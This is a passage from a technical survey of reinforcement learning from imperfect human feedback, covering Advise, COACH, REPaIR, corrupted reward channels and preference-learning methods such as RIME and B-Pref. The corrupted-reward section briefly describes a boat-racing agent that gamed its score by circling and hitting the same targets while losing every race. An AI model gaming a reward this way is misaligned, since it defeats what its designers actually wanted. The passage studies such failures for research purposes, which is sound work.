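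Professional trainers vary their praise in the same way on purpose. Someone teaching a dog to lie down may start by giving it a treat for crouching. Once the dog lies down now and then, a crouch no longer earns a treat, and later it may earn a "no". The same action in the same situation has then received first a "right" and later a "wrong". Advise would treat at least one of them as an error, even though the trainer made no mistake and has had the same goal throughout.

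The rat that learns to pull a chain is another case of this. Griffith and colleagues had replied that the agent's own learning would take over once the labels stopped.

This works for part of the rat's training. When the rat is far from the chain, walking toward it is the best action, because the rat has to reach the chain before it can pull it. The early praise was correct, and it stays correct after the trainer stops giving it. Since Advise ignores silence, the end of the praise does no harm.

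At the chain, touching and pulling compete in the same state. With one optimal action and C = 0.8, five early "right" labels for touching favour it over pulling by 1,024 to 1. The agent would hardly ever try pulling, so it would give the trainer nothing new to praise and would learn little about the reward for pulling. Stopping the labels wouldn't help, because the old ones keep their full weight. The per-action formula gives touching a probability of 0.999 and leaves pulling at 0.5, so the same labels favour touching by only 2 to 1.

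### The label as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind SABL, tested whether ordinary people also adjust their labels to the learner. Earlier studies had found that people give less praise as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. The team therefore looked for a change in the labels' sign, not just their number.

Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing a green area. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green area, some saw it take a safe but slow route around the area, and others saw it take the ideal route. In the third and last round, everyone saw the safe but slow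 route.

All participants then judged the same first step of the slow route. Those who had seen the dog do worse gave it 9.8 on average, those who had seen the slow route twice gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the ideal route gave it −10.8. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

To describe labels of this kind, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

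A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent currently takes each action. An action has a positive advantage if its value is higher than this average.

The dog's three options have values of 0 for standing, 5 for crouching and 10 for lying down. While the dog nearly always stands, V is about 0 and crouching has an advantage of about +5. When it crouches half the time and lies down half the time, V is 7.5, so crouching has an advantage of −2.5 and lying down has an advantage of +2.5. Once it reliably lies down, V is 10, so crouching has an advantage of −5, while lying down has an advantage of 0 and earns no reward. In an earlier draft, MacGlashan and colleagues used a general version of this three-action example to argue that rewarding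 an action and later punishing it is consistent behaviour. They call this strategy "policy shaping" and animal trainers call it "shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method. Bahrpeyma notes that any signal defined relative to the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

The advantage function explains only some of the workers' labels. It predicts a positive label for a dog that has improved and a negative one for a dog that has got worse, and the labels from both groups fit. But a dog that takes the slow route every time is behaving as it usually does, so its advantage is zero and the function predicts a slider position near the middle. Workers instead gave this dog the lowest average rating of all. They seem to have compared its route with the ideal one, as Advise assumes. The experiment refutes the premise that labels don't depend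 on the learner's progress, but it doesn't establish that they depend on progress alone.

### COACH

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. An ordinary actor-critic program has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the second part with a person. If the agent takes action a in state s and receives a label with the numerical value f, it changes the parameters θ of its policy by

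Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is a learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the agent tries some actions more often than others and so gets more labels on them.

When an agent chooses by a softmax with one parameter per action, a label of value f raises the parameter of the action taken, a, by αf(1 − π(a)) and lowers that of every other action b by αfπ(b). Suppose the dog stands with probability 0.8 and crouches or lies down with probability 0.1 each. If it crouches and gets a "right" worth 1 point, then at α = 0.5 the probability of crouching rises from 0.10 to 0.20. A later "wrong" lowers it again. The program keeps no record of earlier labels, so a trainer who has raised the standard doesn't have to cancel old praise one label at a time. Silence has a value of zero,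 so it leaves the policy unchanged.

COACH doesn't need an estimate of C. If labels flip at random, the average label is multiplied by 2C − 1, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction as long as C is above one half. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve, if the average label equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action, as the advantage does.

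A pair of buttons for "right" and "wrong" can give the sign of an advantage, but the proof also needs its size. The teacher would have to criticise walking into the ghost far more strongly than wasting two steps. Converting labels into rewards ran into the same difficulty. In practice, COACH lets people press a button several times or choose a stronger one.

The proof also requires the teacher to know what the agent would usually do, which people can only guess by watching. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) presents a user study on the closely related question of whether people can tell if their feedback has improved a policy. It notes that research on learning from people has focused less on this question than on how agents can use the feedback.

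MacGlashan and colleagues tested how much the meaning of a label matters by training Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in a simulated grid with three kinds of feedback, running each combination 99 times. When the feedback was an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, Q-learning did well, TAMER could fail, and COACH needed a setting that also applied labels to earlier actions. When every move that matched an optimal policy was praised, TAMER and COACH both did well, with TAMER slightly ahead, but Q-learning got stuck repeating loops of praised moves. When the feedback followed the advantage function, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to reach the goal within the time limit in 29% of runs. Each kind of feedback was designed to suit one of the programs, so COACH's success with labels that didn't depend on its progress is more informative. The comparison didn't include Advise or SABL.

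The researchers then used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. A trainer taught it with a game controller whose buttons gave +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

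TAMER sometimes unlearned an action because the trainer had praised it. In one demonstration, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single reward. It then drove forward. TAMER predicts how much praise an action will receive. One reward was much less than it had predicted, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving forward. In COACH, praise of any size makes the action more likely.

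The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew what labels COACH needed and deliberately gave less praise over time. So the robot tests show what COACH can do with suitable labels, but not whether other people would supply them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the algorithm to deep networks and kept the premise that a person's label is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The averages from the dog experiment give some reason to doubt this premise.

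The 26 Pac-Man teachers labelled recordings of a player that never learned anything. This made their labels comparable but gave the teachers no progress to respond to, so their feedback may differ from what they would give a learning agent. Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little difference between people's feedback to an agent they thought could learn and their feedback to a fixed performance, which is reassuring. The same study found that people gave less feedback over time, and that the learner's mistakes could make them give more again.

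### Labels that arrive late, or early

Labels can also get attached to the wrong action, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. The TurtleBot makes between 6 and 24 decisions in that time. Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem by having Pac-Man pause after every move. Loftin and colleagues left two seconds between rats, but one participant still complained of getting the timing wrong.

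To handle the delay in the trainer's feedback, COACH assigns each label to the decision made 0.2 seconds earlier and spreads it over the decisions before that, giving older ones less weight. For the +1 and −1 buttons, the weight halves about every half-second. For the +4 button, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, longer than any of the training sessions, so one press rewards almost everything the robot has done. To teach the robot to find the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived.

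People sometimes give a label before an action instead of after it. In Thomaz and Breazeal's work, for example, people used the feedback channel for what Najar and Chetouani call guidance, which concerns future actions. Cederborg and colleagues add that people also use such a channel just to encourage the learner. People who had a separate button for encouragement used the evaluation button more nearly as the program assumed, so this small change to the interface reduced the need for a more complicated model of the teacher.

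*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that pressing buttons and comparing recordings demand too much concentration and interrupt the interaction, and that robots should instead learn from signals people give without trying. But a person who isn't trying to teach hasn't chosen what the signal refers to, so the program has to infer more of its meaning than it would with a button press.

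## Errors concentrated in particular situations

Advise has no way to represent systematic errors, and a teacher's systematic errors will usually be concentrated in the situations they misunderstand.

### Two teachers who are each right 80% of the time

Two teachers can each give the correct label 80% of the time but make different kinds of errors. The careless teacher knows every correct answer but presses the wrong button at random one time in five. The misinformed teacher never presses the wrong button, but has a false belief that makes every label wrong in the same fifth of the states. A method that fits a single reliability per teacher will estimate C = 0.8 for both.

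The table covers a state that the misinformed teacher gets wrong, where each teacher has labeled the best action several times. It shows the probability that this action is optimal, according to the per-action formula at C = 0.8. The careless teacher's values assume that exactly four labels in five are correct.

| Labels on the best action | Careless teacher | Misinformed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.985 | about 1 in 1,000 |
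| 10 | 0.9998 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | above 0.9999999 | about 1 in a trillion |

Collecting more labels from the careless teacher reduces the risk of error. Each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones among ten is less than 1%. With the misinformed teacher, extra labels make the error worse, because Advise counts each repetition of the same mistake as new evidence.

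The game's points can still outweigh the labels, but each label increases the difference in Q-values needed to do so. If the misinformed teacher has also marked a bad action "right" ten times in that state, the best action's Q-value has to be about 21 points higher than the bad one's, at a temperature of 1.5, before the agent takes the two actions equally often. After twenty labels on each action, the difference has to be about 42 points.

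A program could work out from the labels which kind of teacher it has. A careless teacher gives ten identical labels in a row only about 11% of the time, so a teacher whose labels on each action nearly always agree isn't making random errors. But the misinformed teacher's labels are just as consistent in the states the teacher gets wrong, so the program can't tell from the labels which fifth of the states to distrust.

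### A teacher who doesn't know the joint limits

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm without understanding its joint limits. The person's labels are correct when the arm is far from those limits, but near them the person may praise an efficient path that would bend a joint into an unsafe or impossible position. Sensors can fail in the same way. For example, a vision system might locate objects reliably except when two of them are close together.

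To describe such cases, they define an imperfect-feedback Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function R and discount factor, and adds two feedback functions. F\*(s, a) is the correct feedback, which is higher for better actions and would lead the agent to the optimal policy for R. F(s, a) is the feedback the agent actually receives. A corruption function Γ connects the two:

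F(s, a) = Γ( F\*(s, a) ).

For the arm, Γ reverses some labels near the joint limits and leaves the others unchanged. As printed, Γ depends only on the correct label, but in the examples it must also depend on the state and action. In Advise, by contrast, every label has the same probability of being flipped.

They took the idea of a corruption function from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents whose reward may be wrong. In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race.

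### Why a corrupted signal needs outside information

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent is guaranteed to do well if the corruption could take any form. Their proof pairs each possible world with a second one, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so it can't do well in both.

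The theorem concerns regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in. In the worst case, every agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Although the theorem is about rewards, the same argument applies to an agent that learns only from labels. The two-action example for estimating C had the same kind of ambiguity, between an inverted teacher and a reversed idea of the best action.

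This result assumes that any reward function and any corruption function is possible, so the observed rewards may have no connection to the true ones. Everitt and colleagues also considered much milder conditions, in which only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even with just two corrupt states, they constructed cases in which an agent that tries to infer the true rewards settles in a state with the lowest true reward while another state offers the highest. The agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so observations from other states cannot show that the reward is falsely high.

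The problem becomes solvable if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states give corrupt readings, an agent that gets readings from more than 2q states can take a majority vote, because the true readings outnumber the false ones. For example, if q is 2, readings from five states are enough. A single reading from a state that the designer has made safe from corruption is also enough.

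This solution suits errors that depend on where the observation comes from. If the arm blocks one camera's view of a cup, views from cameras at other angles can correct the error. But people who don't know about the joint limits will make the same mistake from any angle. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgement probably calls for different assumptions.

### REPaIR

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues get their outside information from the environment's reward, which they assume is correct. Their algorithm, Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources (REPaIR), checks each label against the reward before passing it to a learning method such as Advise.

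REPaIR records each state, action and label during an episode and adds up the rewards at the end. For each recorded combination, it stores the highest episode total seen so far. It rescales these totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The trust in a "right" label is the rescaled total, and the trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus that total. REPaIR keeps the label if the trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

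The researchers tested this in a simulation where the agent must put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. The agent earns 100 points for ending the task correctly, loses 10 for ending it at any other time, and loses 1 for every other step. A perfect episode scores 94, and one that runs to the limit of 100 actions scores about −110. With Advise, the thresholds were 0.05 and 0.35.

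Suppose the agent has seen both extremes. The teacher mistakenly marks placing the first object as "wrong", but that action began the perfect episode. Its rescaled total is 1, so the trust in the label is 0 and REPaIR changes the label to "right". The teacher also correctly marks ending the task with both bins empty as "wrong". That action has never led to more than −10 points, so its rescaled total is 0.49, the trust is 0.51, and REPaIR keeps the label.

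An action can be a mistake even if it was part of a very good episode, although the rule is based on the idea that it can't be catastrophic. If the agent adds one object too many, takes it out again and then finishes correctly, the episode totals 92. A teacher who marks the extra object "wrong" is right, but the trust in that label is only 0.01, so REPaIR reverses it. The scale is also misleading before the agent's first success. If the agent has only ever ended too early or run out of time, its best total is −10, so REPaIR would reverse a correct label of "wrong" for ending with empty bins.

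### The bin-filling results

In the simulation, the teacher labelled a randomly chosen share of the states correctly, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The 80% case is the misinformed teacher from the earlier example. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran Advise at ten values of C between 0.01 and 0.99, and compared each with Advise plus REPaIR at C = 0.8. They averaged the results over 30 runs of 100 episodes. The table counts how many of the ten values of C gave each outcome.

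| States labelled correctly | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPaIR significantly better | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| No significant difference | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| REPaIR significantly worse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's headline result, that REPaIR matched or exceeded the performance of Advise in 100% of cases, covers only six cases, one for each column. A column counts as a success if REPaIR did at least as well as Advise at a majority of the ten values of C. Across all 60 comparisons, REPaIR was significantly better in 37 and significantly worse in 12.

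This definition of success is generous. When 60% or 80% of the states had correct labels, adding REPaIR to the rival method Control Sharing did not significantly improve on any of the ten settings and did significantly worse than four. Both cases still count as successes because the other six settings showed no significant difference.

The choice of values for C also favors REPaIR. Half of them are below 0.5, which makes Advise treat praise as criticism. A designer who expects a mostly correct teacher would not choose those values, so outperforming them in the last three columns means little. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues note that results were best when the trust setting matched the teacher's actual quality, so the values that did better than REPaIR were probably sensible ones.

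The experiment supports using REPaIR when the designer has no idea how good the teacher is. The clearest case is when 40% of the labels were correct, where REPaIR did better than all ten values of C. But REPaIR significantly improved on learning without a teacher only when at least 60% of the labels were correct.

The two thresholds also need tuning. The researchers say that the right values depend on the task and the learning method but not on the teacher's quality, so a designer could set them in advance. They used different thresholds for each of the three learning methods in the simulation, and changed the Advise thresholds when they moved to a robot.

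### The robot test and the need for a correct reward

The robot arm had to find and grasp a cup by moving its gripper over a four-by-four grid. A camera system acted as the teacher and gave a "right" whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in 25% of the states and partly blocked it in another 12.5%, so a good move could receive a "wrong". The reward came from the gripper itself, which couldn't close fully when it was holding the cup.

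The researchers ran each method five times, for 40 episodes per run, and measured the area under the learning curve. Advise with REPaIR averaged 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Advise alone at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.44). REPaIR's advantage over Advise at C = 0.8 was only 6%. That comparison is more useful than the one with C = 0.2, which makes Advise interpret feedback from a mostly accurate camera as its opposite. The test shows that REPaIR can run on a real robot, but it is very weak evidence that REPaIR helps.

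REPaIR depends completely on the reward being correct. Suppose the person who wrote the arm's reward also forgot about the joint limits. An unsafe shortcut that reaches the target then gets a high total reward, so REPaIR accepts the misinformed teacher's praise for it. If a better-informed teacher marks the shortcut "wrong", REPaIR may reverse that correct label.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that a sparse reward is easy to define because it only has to identify the goal and the states to avoid. This holds for a task with a cup, where the gripper can detect whether it has succeeded, but less so for tasks where people give feedback because nobody has managed to define success. When the reward is correct, the agent can eventually learn the task from it without a teacher, so REPaIR can at most speed up learning.

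### Errors that depend on what the teacher is judging

When nobody can write the reward, a program can learn one from a teacher who compares two stretches of behaviour. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of learning when the teacher's errors follow a pattern. They define N(τ₁, τ₂) as the probability that the teacher compares stretches τ₁ and τ₂ incorrectly. If N is the same for every pair, the errors are uniform, and 1 − N corresponds to C. If N depends on features of the behaviour, the noise is feature-dependent.

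They simulated several patterns of teacher error. With similarity noise, the teacher makes more mistakes when the two stretches of behavior look alike. With magnitude noise, the mistakes depend on differences in the force at the robot's joints, since large forces can make a movement look unstable. With margin noise, the mistakes fall on the pairs that the learned reward function currently rates most nearly equal, so the affected pairs change as the program learns. Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the other patterns.

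The main test used RIME, a method designed to remove uniform errors. RIME discards or reverses answers that strongly disagree with the learned reward function. The table gives the final scores for a few of the patterns in three simulated walking and running tasks, each averaged over five runs.

| Task | Wrong answers | Uniform | Similarity | Margin | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
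| Walker | 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 | 762 |
| | 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 | 170 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| | 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 | 326 |
| | 40% | 102 | 89 | 120 | 91 |

Patterned errors often did more damage than uniform ones. When 10% of answers were wrong, patterned errors led to a lower average score in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and pattern, but many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In HalfCheetah with 40% wrong answers, the agent still learned something with uniform errors but almost nothing with margin noise. RIME can recognize an error only when the answer contradicts a clear prediction from the learned reward function, and margin noise puts the errors where that function has no clear prediction.

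In Walker at 40% noise, however, similarity noise did much less damage than uniform noise. Li and colleagues explain that similar stretches usually earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them does little to mislead the program. We therefore can't tell from an error rate alone how harmful a teacher's mistakes are. By the same reasoning, the misinformed teacher would do much more harm through errors about joint limits than through errors about choices that hardly matter.

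The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to remove errors. RIME was the best of the four in 6% of the HalfCheetah cases, 37% of the Walker cases and 44% of the Quadruped cases. They take this as a sign that removing errors may not help when the errors follow a pattern. If the four methods were equally good, each would be best in a quarter of cases. RIME fell below that share on HalfCheetah, which supports their view, but exceeded it on Walker and Quadruped.

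They also used the Qwen 2.5 VL models, which process images and text, as teachers. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, and the agent scored −201. With uniform errors at the same rate, it scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, and none of the models taught the agent to succeed. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, so comparisons between model sizes aren't reliable.

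### Finding the gaps in what a person has taught

A designer who knew where a teacher's errors were concentrated could direct questions there. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a case in which feedback is biased in a fixed fraction of situations and an oracle flags those situations. The program concentrates its questions on them and takes the majority answer. However many questions it asks, it can identify the right reward function only if the teacher's answers there still depend on which reward function is right. The oracle is also a strong assumption, since a real program would have to find the unreliable situations itself.

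Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for these gaps in demonstrations instead of labels. A person guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee might keep the cup upright but pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The cup's angle stays much the same across demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop varies widely. The program compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulated demonstrations by teachers who did or didn't attend to that feature. It identifies the features that the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

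A standard model of demonstrations uses one number for how consistently a person acts on their goals, but Merker and colleagues use a separate number for each feature. This lets the program rely on the original demonstrations for the features they covered well and on the new demonstrations for those they left out. The original demonstrations still don't show whether the person neglected the laptop or didn't care about it, so the program has to query the person.

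The researchers tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants gave new demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after the robot had named the neglected feature. Only the last condition improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. Much of the difference came from how the program used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave extra weight to the neglected feature in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce the participants' workload either, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

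In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, the robot asks for comparisons instead of new demonstrations. They describe related work as treating poor teaching as "localized failures of supervision rather than uniform noise". Their program keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features and discards what it inferred about neglected ones. It then chooses pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and tells the person what to focus on.

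In simulation, this did 13% better on average than a standard method after five questions, and the largest gain in any setting was 31%. The advantage depends on correctly identifying which features were neglected. If the program classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to relearn it. Telling the simulated person to focus on one neglected feature also helped at first but then began to hurt, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

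A second study with 12 people found that both the choice of questions and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward. But in both studies with people, the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features. The results show that questions aimed at neglected features can help, but not that the program can identify which features real people neglect when they teach.

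The detection method can also miss errors, because it relies on neglected features varying from one demonstration to the next. A person who doesn't know about the joint limits might guide the arm through the same unsafe bend every time. The joint angles would then vary very little, and the program would classify that part of the task as well taught.

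## Comparisons, and errors that grow as the options get closer

In preference learning, the teacher watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and took 3 to 5 seconds to choose. One network learned a reward function that predicted their choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about an hour of this feedback.

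Comparisons suit the dog trainer whose standards rise. The trainer may prefer a crouch to standing and later prefer lying down to a crouch, and both preferences fit one ranking. But the agent gets no points from the environment here, so it has no other source of information to correct the teacher's wrong answers. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on how the program models the teacher's errors.

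### How often the better option wins

The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model. If the two clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the teacher prefers the first with probability

P = e^(βR₁) / ( e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)) ).

The sensitivity β, often called the rationality level, determines how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfect reliability. A negative β describes an inverted teacher, who tends to choose the option with the lower reward. Hosseini and colleagues simulated their inverted teacher this way.

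The table gives the probability of choosing the better clip under three models. The second has a constant error rate, as in Advise. In the third, a Boltzmann teacher answers at random 10% of the time.

| Gap in reward | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Constant 10% error | Boltzmann with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 90% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90% | 90.7% |
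| 10 | 99.995% | 90% | 95.0% |

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore sometimes choose β by its effect on the answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the reward function. That corresponds to an average C of about 0.95, but most of the errors fall on pairs with similar rewards.

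The same idea can describe labels on single clips. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) replaces the second clip with a fixed threshold, so the simulated teacher labels clips reliably unless they score close to the threshold. Its errors are more like a person's than those of the 2013 oracle, which was just as likely to be wrong on obvious moves as on difficult ones.

### A slip on an easy choice

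With β = 1 and a reward gap of 10 between two clips, a Boltzmann teacher picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 answers. People press the wrong key more often than that. Under this model, one such slip favours a reward function that rates the two clips equally over the true one by about 11,000 to 1. If the model instead assumes a constant error rate of 10%, the slip has a probability of 0.1 under the true reward function, and the ratio is only 5 to 1.

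Slips at a constant rate can also produce answers that no reward function fits well. Suppose a teacher knows that clip A is better than B and B is better than C, but presses the wrong key on one answer in ten. The teacher then picks the better clip 90% of the time in all three pairs. In the Boltzmann model, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C 98.8% of the time, so no set of rewards can produce 90% for all three. If the teacher compares each pair equally often, the best fit predicts 84% for A against B and for B against C, and 96% for A against C.

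This fit orders the clips correctly but spaces them evenly, even if A is barely better than B and C is far worse than both. A Boltzmann teacher would often choose B over A and almost never choose C, so the frequency of its errors would indicate how far apart the options are.

Christiano and colleagues handled slips with the mixture in the last column of the table. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference between the options. The predicted probability of an answer becomes 0.9P + 0.05, so no answer has a probability below 5%, and the slip in the earlier example counts for only 10 to 1. Deep Policy Shaping applies the same correction to "right" and "wrong" labels when C is 0.95.

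### Simulated teachers with different faults

To test how well methods cope with imperfect teachers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of simulated ones. Each starts from an oracle that always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and then has one fault added:

- The stochastic teacher follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers, whatever the gap.
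- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step back in time multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The equal teacher calls two clips equally good if their rewards are close.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the equal teacher, but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On a four-legged walking task, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. Forcing a teacher to choose between two nearly equal clips can therefore be worse than letting it decline, even when every forced choice is correct.

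Later researchers have mostly focused on teachers who make mistakes. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, introduced the filtering method that Li and colleagues later tested with patterned errors. The method drops answers whose probability under its current reward function falls below a threshold that changes during training, and reverses any with a probability below one in a thousand. This targets mistakes on easy choices, which the Boltzmann model handles worst. RIME also trains the reward function on a measure of novelty before the first comparison, so that the filter doesn't start from random predictions.

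Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, which has no filter. With 30% of answers reversed, RIME scored 741 in a walking task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, and succeeded at pressing a button 80% of the time, compared with 22%. The next table shows how RIME's performance fell as errors increased. The last column gives results with twice as many answers.

| Task | Answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the answers |
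|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (score) | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press (success) | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the number of answers recovered much of the loss, but not all. This is roughly what we would expect from information theory, since an answer that is wrong 30% of the time carries at most 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.53-bit maximum at a 10% error rate.

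*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward networks at once. Each network picks the 60% of answers that best fit its own predictions and passes them to another network for training, which makes it harder for one network to reinforce its own mistakes. The agent also copies one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of answers reversed, it succeeded in up to 90% of attempts at simulated robot-arm tasks. On a hammering task, its success rate was about 70 percentage points above that of rival methods given the same demonstrations. But the demonstrations require an expert teacher, which noisy comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn this well from unreliable answers alone.

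A designer's rough guess at the reward can serve a similar purpose. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to a reward function that exists before training, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object. They tested this on the button-pressing task, with these success rates:

| Method | Stochastic teacher | 10% mistaken | 15% mistaken |
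|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a hand-written guess | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With a guess written by a language model | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a guess learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The stochastic column can't be compared directly with the other two, because Cao and colleagues used a different learning method and a shorter training run for it. But the drop between 10% and 15% mistakes is clear. An initial guess offers limited protection, because the program still needs correct answers to detect where the guess is wrong.

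### What happens with people

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons, and PEBBLE did significantly worse.

If the students had made errors at random, 100 answers at this error rate would have carried at most 3 bits, enough to tell apart about eight possibilities. That seems too little to teach a backflip. More probably, many disagreements were over clips that were almost equally good, or the students were judging something the experts' reward function didn't measure.

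The second explanation seems likely for some other human data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human answers contradicted the task's reward in two datasets about a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. In simulated tasks, all the methods tested got worse as the error rate approached 50%. The paper describes the human disagreement as noise, but a Boltzmann teacher with a positive β prefers the better clip at least half the time at any gap. Unless the datasets are very small, a disagreement rate of 60% means these people weren't Boltzmann teachers for that reward function, however low their sensitivity.

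Tests with human teachers can also make the teachers look better than they are. Cao and colleagues tested their method with five volunteers, who gave 400 answers on a window-opening task. The method learned faster than PEBBLE, but the screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers could see a version of the correct answer.

### The objection that people are not Boltzmann teachers

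The main argument for the Boltzmann model is that it assumes little. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who settles for good enough options, which fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice probabilities with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann probabilities have the highest entropy, so they add no further assumptions. For a given set of options, each possible shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β.

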